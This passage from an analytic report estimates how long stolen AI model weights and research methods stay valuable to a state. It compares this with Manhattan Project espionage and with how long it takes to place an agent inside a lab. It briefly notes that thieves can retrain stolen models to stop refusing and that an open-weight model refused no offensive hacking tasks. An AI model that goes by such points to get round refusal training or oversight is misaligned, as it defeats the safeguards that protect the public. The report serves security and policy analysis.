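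By 1947 it was also harder to get in. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had left as the project shrank after the war, and the KGB, short of atomic sources, hoped Seborer might return to Los Alamos. He applied for a civilian job there in May 1947 but withdrew a month later for unknown reasons. Koval had a better opening, because Monsanto, which ran the Dayton plant, offered to keep him on when the Army discharged him in February 1946. He declined, ending his tenure after eighteen months, because a new security check would probably have exposed the lies he had told the Army.

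One deliberate placement did work in time. Julius Rosenberg urged Russell McNutt, a civil engineer in New York and a fellow communist, to apply to Kellex, a contractor that was designing the main uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Kellex hired him, and in 1944 he became the KGB's first really active American source on the bomb, about two years after Moscow made it a priority. Like Montes, he needed only one new job to reach secrets. The KGB then wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he had a family and had put money into a summer resort, so he stayed in New York.

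The Soviets also failed with many people who were already inside. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, rebuffed every approach that historians know of. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, volunteered to help, but the FBI had bugged the house where he made the offer, and he lost his place on the project. The Soviets couldn't reliably get an insider when they wanted one, though those they did get in 1944 could start spying almost at once.

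### Where an AI lab differs

The Manhattan Project had a single goal, and thousands of its workers left soon after achieving it. An agent who arrived two years late might have found no job available. Frontier labs have no such end date, so in this respect the project was a harder target for slow placement than they are.

The Army also decided where its soldiers went, so Koval, Greenglass and Seborer all joined the project without applying to it. Frontier labs hire their own staff, so a state can aim an agent at the lab it wants, but the agent has to beat the other applicants, and an outside authority is unlikely to post a spy there by accident. Wartime conditions also helped the Soviets in other ways, because the Army made only a cursory check of Koval's background and American counterintelligence worried much more about Germany than about the Soviet Union, an ally. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass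 were all communists, and a state whose cause appeals to fewer researchers could not count on finding so many willing helpers.

The Manhattan Project's secrets stayed useful much longer than an AI lab's are likely to. Greenglass sent his notes in mid-1945, and the Soviets tested their own plutonium bomb four years later. The design was still useful then because a bomb that worked in 1945 would still work in 1949, and the Soviets needed those years to find uranium and build reactors anyway. A state that took four years to use a stolen AI model would have a model far weaker than those anyone could rent.

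## How quickly stolen model weights lose value

A stolen AI model will write code and answer questions as well in 2030 as it did on the day of the theft, though it will lack information about events after its training. The thief's lead over everyone else shrinks as better models appear, many of which anyone can rent or download.

If a state steals a model for a particular job and it does that job well enough, the model stays just as useful for it when a better one comes out. But if the state wants better AI than it could get otherwise, the stolen model loses its value as soon as the state can get an equally good one by other means.

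### The usable lead

A stolen model's shelf life runs from the theft until the thief has an equally good model that it built itself or obtained lawfully. The *usable lead* is that shelf life minus the time the thief needs to get the stolen model running. Suppose a state copies a lab's best model on 1 January, has it running on 1 February, and can download an equally good open-weight model on 1 April. Its usable lead is two months. If it had needed until May to get the stolen model running, it would have had no usable lead, because the open-weight model was already available.

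Once a lab has released a model, customers can lawfully rent access to it through the lab's interface, and they will get the next version too. The weights of a released model are therefore worth stealing mainly for a state that needs its own copy, perhaps because the lab won't serve that state or because the state doesn't want the lab to see what it is doing. For such a state, the relevant comparison is with open-weight models, which it can also run on its own machines.

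### Three or four months overall

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that score, 93 days earlier. By December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

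The 93-day gap will grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so the gap on release day is more useful to a thief. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so a state that stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have been ahead of the free alternatives for that long. Most earlier open-weight models were further behind at release. Raschka counts 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, so a state that refused to rely on Chinese models would get a longer lead from theft.

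The research group Epoch AI uses a different scale, its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models lagged behind closed models by three months on average, or about 7 points. For the first five months of 2026, it put the lag at four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By this measure, open-weight models have improved about as fast as closed ones but have not caught up.

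In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress, yet Epoch counted a lag of only four months. The two can differ partly because closed models improve in jumps. If the best closed score rises from 150 to 158 in May and an open-weight model scores 151 in July, the open-weight model is 7 points behind, but closed models passed its score only two months earlier. Progress may also have been faster in 2026 than the longer average. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which was above the earlier trend.

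Stolen weights stay ahead of the models a thief could rent for even less time. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1 at 166 points, and they put newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of both. At the time, Fable 5.1 had been out for less than two months.

### Longer gaps on cybersecurity and private tests

Open-weight models seem to be further behind on cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The best open-weight model on it in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

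Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after that. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for a model to attack. On three new ranges, Kimi did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This fits AISI's July estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

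In one set of tests, however, an open-weight model was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged that model, GLM-5.2, similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar on cybersecurity to one from February 2026.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on the nine with public data and eight to ten months on the eight with private data. Developers may have tuned their open-weight models to the public tests, or the private tests may cover skills in which those models are weaker. If the private tests measure the gap more accurately, a stolen model stays ahead of open-weight models for about three times as long as Raschka's figure suggests.

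### How fast the frontier moves

The evaluation organisation METR tracks how quickly AI models improve by measuring their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. It then runs each model on the same tasks, plots a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

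The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. A model with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour piece of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and METR likens its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't yet know the project.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By November they were doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

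At the November pace, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If the best open-weight model could manage eight-hour tasks, the stolen one could manage tasks of about fourteen hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found almost the same ratio, 1.74, by fitting METR's data with a longer lag (4.4 months) and a longer doubling time for closed models (5.5 months). It also found that open-weight models' time horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would shorten the lead if it continued.

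The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious criticism is that the benchmark tasks differ too much from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that is typical,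 three extra months of progress are worth less to a state doing practical work than the benchmarks imply, and a stolen model would fall behind more slowly.

### A two-month lead after a six-year wait

If the gap is three months and getting the weights running takes one month, the usable lead is two months. The one month is an assumption. A team with the right hardware and software ready might need only days, while a team that first had to work out the model's architecture could need much longer.

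The table applies the same month to the other estimates. The last column divides six years, the length of the student's placement described at the start of this report, by each gap.

| Estimate | Gap | Usable lead | Gaps in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day | 64 days | About 1 month | 34 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 2 months | 24 |
| Epoch AI, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 3 months | 18 |
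| Mozilla, from METR's data | 4.4 months | 3.4 months | 16 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months | 10 to 12 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 7 to 9 months | 7 to 9 |

The student would therefore arrive after 24 three-month gaps, or 20 of METR's doublings. Both figures assume today's pace continues, and for the doublings that assumption soon gives absurd results. Twenty doublings would multiply a time horizon by about a million, turning METR's November figure of about 27 hours for the best public models into some 14,000 years of full-time work.

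Doublings of the time horizon also represent unequal improvements in the models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The number of doublings is a rough measure of how much time has passed at the current rate, but a much poorer measure of how much better the models will be.

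The pace isn't steady either. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If closed models improve faster and open-weight ones still follow three months later, the lead stays the same length but each month of it is worth more. If open-weight developers can't keep up, the lead also gets longer.

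Even if the state stole the lab's newest model, it would have waited 72 months for a two-month lead over open-weight models. To stay ahead, it would have to steal again each time they caught up.

### Does the next generation make theft pointless?

Luisa Rodriguez asked Sella Nevo almost this question in 2024, just after his team at RAND had written its study of weight theft. He said the answer depends on what the attacker wants (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). If countries were competing to have the most capable models, he thought the arrival of the next generation mattered, though even then a theft might put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried more about someone using a model to do "something terrible". If a model could do that, he didn't much care that the company would have a better one a few months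 later.

The estimate of "years" now looks too long for most thieves, because any state can download a model that is within months of the frontier. Nevo's second argument still holds, but only for dangerous abilities that open-weight models lack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A state that wanted this ability in late 2026 did not need to steal a model to get it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that limiting access to one powerful closed model made little difference once free models were so close behind.

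If open-weight models do lack the ability, a stolen model can be worth having even if its lead is short. A state that needs a model to break into one well-defended network has to succeed only once, and it can keep the information it steals long after open-weight models have caught up. The stolen model also stays useful until the people it threatens improve their defences.

### Weights that keep their lead longer

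*Unreleased models.* All the gaps above start on the day a closed model became available to the public. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. A thief who copies it on the first day and needs a month to get it running has a usable lead of five months instead of two. For the first two of those five months, nobody outside the lab can rent the model.

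Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead a lab's unreleased models are. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors progress faster. If a lab is further ahead in private than its releases suggest, its unreleased weights are worth more than the gap between public models implies.

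*Freedom from safeguards.* A lab can monitor how customers use a rented model and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Nevo, a thief can avoid both protections by running the model privately and training it to stop refusing. A state might therefore prefer an older stolen model to a newer rented one for work the newer one would refuse.

But an open-weight model can offer the same freedom. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety organisation. Stolen weights keep this advantage only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

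Knowledge of the lab's methods gained from the weights may help a thief with several later models, so it can stay useful after the stolen model loses its lead. But the weights don't include the training data or a record of failed experiments. The thief could also train its own models on the stolen model's answers, although a paying customer can do some of that through the public interface.

A state without strong AI labs might need years to build a model comparable to one it could steal, but it can usually download one instead. Theft therefore gains it about as much time as it gains any other thief. That would change if companies stopped publishing strong models or governments prevented them from doing so. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban would affect a state less if it had already stolen a good model.

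China is in the opposite position. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, and Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released. If the government can use those, a model stolen from an American lab would give it a shorter lead than the comparison with open-weight models suggests.

### What a thief can run

A thief can run only as many copies of a model as it has chips for. A single copy is cheap to run, but a state would need a large data centre to run thousands of copies all day. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and most other states have far less.

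A shortage of chips limits how much work a state can get out of any model, whether it stole, downloaded or built it. Chips running stolen weights are also unavailable for training the state's own models. But a state short of chips would find it hardest to train a frontier model itself, so the theft saves it more.

A stolen model can also lose its usefulness early if the state that stole it is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A year after the theft, a free model running on one card might do the same work as the stolen model, which would still need a rack of scarce chips.

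## How quickly stolen research insights lose value

Unlike a stolen weight file, a stolen method can serve several generations of models. If a lab finds a way to halve the computing power that training takes, a thief who learns it needs half as much for the next model, and for the one after that if the method still works.

A stolen method gives the thief an advantage until a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it. For some innovations that takes only weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years.

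### Weeks or years

An insight can stay useful long after it stops being secret. Developers still build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, but nobody would gain anything by stealing it now. A stolen insight can also lose its value while it is still secret, if the lab it came from finds a better one.

How soon others find an insight depends partly on what they can see from outside. RAND's example of an easily noticed insight is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Anyone who used such a model could tell that the approach worked, so rivals knew what to build even if they didn't know how. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, so rivals have no reason to look for it.

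An insight also lasts longer if it works on many kinds of model and chip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say improvements to the main training run, such as new architectures, have historically brought large, lasting gains. A tweak that suits only one model will probably stop being useful when the lab replaces that model.

The lab may also publish the research itself. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well each generation of its models predicted text. Anthropic published its own in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Labs rarely share such data. A spy who had copied Anthropic's record in November would have had it for a few weeks before it was public.

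### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much the computing power needed to train a model of a given standard falls each year. RAND's report cites a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which this requirement halved about every eight months, meaning it fell by a factor of just under three each year.

A later estimate is about twice as high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability equals *k* times the logarithm of its training computation, plus a term *b* for the quality of its methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297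 a year. The training computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

That figure is very uncertain, because small changes in *k* change it a lot. The two older Llama families give estimates of fourfold and fivefold gains a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, which the researchers distrust. Their full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. When they looked only at the models with the best methods for their time, which were not always the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

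Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and estimated efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate of the four concerns the cost of running a model, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training one. For training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly gains of two- to sixfold, based on research published in 2024.

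The labs' own accounts support the upper half of these ranges. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, a spy at Anthropic could steal methods that other labs don't yet have.

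### Turning a stolen gain into months

Suppose a stolen insight makes training *m* times as efficient, and the thief's own methods would otherwise have improved by a factor of *g* each year. Without the theft, the thief would have reached the same efficiency after *t* years, where *g* to the power *t* equals *m*. Solving for *t* gives the lead:

years of lead = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

A thief who steals a twofold gain while the field improves sixfold a year gets ln(2)/ln(6), or 0.39 years. That is 4.6 months.

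| Yearly progress (*g*) | Source of the rate | Lead from a twofold gain | Lead from a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 9.0 months | 30 months |
| 3 | Halving about every eight months, rounded up | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best methods only | 3.8 months | 13 months |

The formula assumes that without the theft, the thief would have kept pace with the field by reading its papers and doing its own research. A country with few researchers might progress at only half the field's speed, in which case the same stolen insights would save it twice as many months.

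The formula gives the size of the lead but not how long it lasts. Suppose the twofold gain stays secret for two years and combines well with everything the thief discovers in the meantime. For those two years, the thief is 4.6 months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. If another company publishes the method after six weeks, the lead ends then, because the thief could have learned the method without stealing it. The lead also ends if a better technique makes the stolen one redundant.

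The thief also needs time to put an insight to use. A better way to clean training data doesn't help the thief until it trains its next large model, and by then others may have found the same method. Methods applied after the main training run are usually cheaper and quicker to use, and the thief can try them on a model it already has.

Faster research shortens the lead. If the whole field's methods began to improve at twice the present rate, every lead in the table would halve. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, but this finding concerns one company and measures more than efficiency. AI systems that run experiments would also shorten leads by helping rivals find the same methods sooner.

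### Most single tricks are small

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a technique that makes training 1.2 times as efficient equals about five weeks of progress.

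A spy who steals ten methods with a twofold gain each also gets much less than a thousandfold improvement, because the gains don't fully multiply. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together produced only 7.9. At a sixfold improvement per year, that cuts the lead from 21 months to 14.

Larger gains often depend on how much computing power the thief has. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as models grow. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they trained models to a higher standard.

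Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same effect with invented numbers. A method might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the method gives a lead of less than three weeks to a thief who only has enough computing power for the smaller run, and nine months to one who has enough for the larger run.

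But the computer may not have to be as large as outsiders thought. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs is bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring big computing clusters, since good enough methods would let smaller, unmonitored clusters train dangerous models. By the same reasoning, more states could use a method stolen from Anthropic than the older estimates of its training runs implied.

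Some of the most valuable methods may concern data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, pairing recipes from different years with datasets from different years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a thief could use one without the other. Together they amount to an efficiency gain of about 1.9 times a year, well below the other estimates, but Patel and Han used only small models and public methods. They think that filtering data may matter less for large models, and that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

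### Four months from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building a similar model, R1, in a paper dated 22 January 2025.

That interval can be explained without theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's results at least partly to algorithmic innovations, among which they count distillation (training one model on another's outputs). DeepSeek could also see that o1 worked, and it may have started on the idea before o1 came out. Whether DeepSeek discovered the method or imitated it doesn't affect how long a stolen copy would have stayed valuable, because any state could read the paper after January 2025.

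The method was worth much more than four months of ordinary progress. Kaplan's article compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Most of that difference probably came from the later training, in which o1 learned to reason. If points on Anthropic's index are similar to points on Epoch AI's, the 15.5-point difference equals about thirteen months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, and that reasoning models were the cause.

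A thief who stole the method on the day of o1's release would therefore have had a large lead for only four months, minus the time needed to train their own model. An earlier theft would have been more valuable. If OpenAI had a working version six months before the release, a spy who stole it then would have had it for ten months before DeepSeek's paper appeared.

Other companies took longer to get as much from the idea. Anthropic announced its first model with "extended thinking" on 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. The comment suggests that the same method may have sped up both companies, a year apart.

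If so, a capable lab needed about a year to benefit fully from an idea whose outline was public, and a spy who could explain the details would have been useful for most of that year. But according to Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80 percent of that acceleration to AI that helps with research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments. Under either estimate, a late gain from reasoning methods could explain only a little of the acceleration, unless some of the gain attributed to AI's help actually came from those methods.

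In an older example, a correction took over two years to be published. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and others published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that those rules gave too little weight to data. Gundlach and colleagues, who identified this correction as the other of the two big changes, estimate that it made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. A lab that had worked it out in early 2020 and kept it secret could have had an advantage for 26 months, though a smaller one at first, because the correction matters more for bigger models. Some lab may have done that, since it is unclear which rules many developers followed.

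| Insight | First public sign | Lawful alternative | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's paper, January 2025 | About 4 months |
| Reasoning models, another lab's version | o1, September 2024 | Anthropic's extended thinking, February 2025 | More than 5 months |
| How to divide a training budget | Flawed rules, January 2020 | Correction, March 2022 | 26 months |

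The table probably understates shelf lives, because it includes only secrets that became public. Nobody outside a lab can date the rediscovery of a method that the lab has never revealed. Reasoning models were also unusually easy to notice. A hidden improvement in training could easily last longer than four months, even if it is worth far less.

### Knowledge that ages more slowly

Many of a lab's experiments fail, and the lab has little reason to publish those results. Competitors who repeat the failures have just as little reason, so a thief can't find them in a journal a few months later. The Soviet Union benefited from this kind of knowledge when it learned which American methods of separating uranium had worked.

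Failures can make up much of the cost of research. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model that came before R1, but that figure excluded all earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by RAND estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Much of that hardware had other uses, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure what the failures cost. Still, a thief who knew only the final recipe would have missed most of what DeepSeek had paid to learn.

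Tadepalli uses a model, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. Suppose a thief knows a lab's failures and can therefore skip half of its own tests. This doubles its effective computing power, so it progresses 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. In a year it makes more than sixteen months of progress, a lead of more than four months. A twofold efficiency gain provides roughly the same lead when efficiency improves sixfold a year. The thief would gain more if it also saved its researchers' time.

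A list of failures can mislead, though. Davidson notes that some methods do nothing or even hurt performance in small training runs but help in large ones. A thief who rules out an idea because it failed in 2026 may miss the point at which it starts to work.

*Engineering practice.* Patel and Han describe what tends to go wrong as training runs grow: the numbers inside the model become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, memory runs out, or training becomes too slow to finish. Engineers who have kept large clusters running know which warning signs matter and what to try first. This knowledge can stay useful through several models, but some of what an agent learned on Nvidia's chips would be of little use to a state that trains on Huawei's.

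*Research plans.* A stolen plan initially has more useful time left than a method already in a product, because the lab has not yet done the work it describes. It can also keep a thief from spending heavily on the weaker approach. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index, oaoage reports. A state that had known in advance which approach would do better could have used its chips for reasoning models from the start.

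Labs treat such knowledge as sensitive. Anthropic redacted so much from METR's assessment that METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. McCandlish accepted that publishing the scale of Anthropic's training runs would put the company at some disadvantage to its competitors, although nobody could learn how to train a model from that figure alone.

*Personal skill.* Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights exist only as tacit knowledge in experts' minds. For example, a good researcher may be able to guess from a strange result whether the idea or the code is at fault, without being able to write down how. This kind of skill takes years to go out of date, but an agent can acquire it only by doing the work, and her state benefits fully only if she goes home or trains others. The state could also get this skill without espionage by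 openly hiring an experienced researcher.

### One theft or a steady supply

Suppose a lab makes one useful discovery a month and each stays secret for four months. An agent who copies everything in one night gets four discoveries that are still secret. A month later one of them is public, and after four months they all are.

An agent who stays for two years gets the same four discoveries on her first day and one more each month, 28 in all. Throughout her stay, her state has four discoveries that are not yet public, because each month she supplies a new one and an older one is published. Within four months of her leaving, all of them are public. Real discoveries arrive less regularly, and a lab that restricts what each employee sees would keep many of them from her, but the comparison would be similar.

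A single theft can bring a state level with a lab, but the state will fall behind again if its own research is slower. If the lab's methods improve sixfold in the following year and the state's only threefold, the lab's methods will then be twice as good, which puts the state 4.6 months behind at the lab's pace. After two years at the same rates, the lab's methods will be four times as good and the state more than nine months behind. If the state still had an agent inside who took two months to pass on each discovery, and its engineers could use each one immediately, it would stay about two months behind.

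An agent who stays at the lab can also learn which discoveries matter. A promising idea and a dead end may look much the same when the files are stolen, but six months later she knows which one went into the next model. Her handlers can then ask her about the parts their own engineers couldn't get to work.

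## How quickly employees of AI companies reach secrets

An agent can pass on a lab's discoveries only once she has a job that lets her see them. If she starts as a school-leaver, nearly all the wait comes before she applies for that job. Someone a lab would already hire may need only months.

### Years to qualify, weeks to get hired

Many researchers at frontier labs have doctorates. A student who starts university at 18 and goes straight on to an American doctorate usually finishes at 27 or 28. Engineers can join sooner, since labs also hire people with a first degree and a few years of good work.

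Some people join AI companies after a much longer career. In July 2025 OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who is now awaiting trial over a recorder hidden in its offices. His lawyers say he has lived in the United States for 15 years and attended MIT and the University of California, Berkeley (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). Prosecutors say he has worked in technology in the San Francisco area for a decade. He worked at Meta and then at a start-up, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). By these dates, he had lived in the country for about 14 years when he joined OpenAI and had worked for nearly nine of those years.

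OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so nobody planning a career in 2011 could have aimed at either. If a state had needed ten years, roughly the median for the older spy cases, to get an agent into OpenAI by 2026, it would have had to start in 2016, when the lab was tiny and little known outside the field. A state could more easily have steered a student towards computer science and picked the employer later. By the time AI labs became obvious targets, an agent with an ordinary software job could have applied to work at one.

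Fellowships can shorten the last part of the preparation. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people for several months to do research under its staff's guidance, and the company has reported that more than 40 percent of the first group later joined full-time. Fellows mostly work with open-weight models and public interfaces, so the programme would improve an agent's chance of getting a job but give her access to few secrets.

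Hiring itself is quick by comparison. In its interview guide, OpenAI tells applicants to expect a CV review, introductory calls, a skills test and then four to six hours of final interviews over a day or two. It aims to reply within about a week at both the start and the end of the process. Scheduling and a notice period at the old job can easily extend hiring to two or three months. Koecher waited ten months between applying to the CIA and starting there.

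The table estimates how long it takes to reach secrets from four starting points. It assumes three months from application to first day and another six before the new employee works on something worth stealing. It also assumes an engineer needs a four-year degree and three years of experience.

| Starting point | Time to become employable | Application to first day | First day to useful access | Total |
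|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-leaver who takes a doctorate | 9 to 10 years | 3 months | 6 months | 10 to 11 years |
| School-leaver who becomes an engineer | 7 years | 3 months | 6 months | Nearly 8 years |
| Doctoral student with two years left | 2 years | 3 months | 6 months | Nearly 3 years |
| Someone a lab would already hire | None | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Only the degrees have fairly fixed lengths, so the other figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That would barely matter for the school-leavers, but the total for the person a lab would already hire could be anywhere from four and a half to eighteen months, instead of nine. Montes, who started from a similar position, took just over a year.

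The table also leaves out the chance that a candidate is never hired. Labs turn down most applicants, including very good ones, so a state could spend ten years on one student and then see her rejected. She could apply to other labs or try again a year later, but a state that wanted to be fairly sure of placing someone would need several candidates.

### What a new employee can see

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024, wrote an essay about the company in July 2025, shortly after leaving. During his year there, the staff grew from just over 1,000 to over 3,000, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues.

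A company that triples in a year has to give important work to people it has only just hired. An agent who joined such a lab could get that work without waiting for a long-serving colleague to retire, as she might have to in a ministry. She would also be one of many newcomers, so her colleagues would be less likely to notice if she asked about things outside her job.

A fast-growing lab can still keep secrets from newcomers. French-Owen said that OpenAI's chat system had several workspaces, each with its own permissions, and that the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than other information. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on the reasoning model o1 had to check that colleagues had been told about the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. An agent who joined a different team in early 2024 might have heard little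 about the reasoning method before o1's release, when the method was most valuable to a thief.

Labs restrict model weights even more tightly. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. A new engineer might use a model all day without ever being able to copy its weights.

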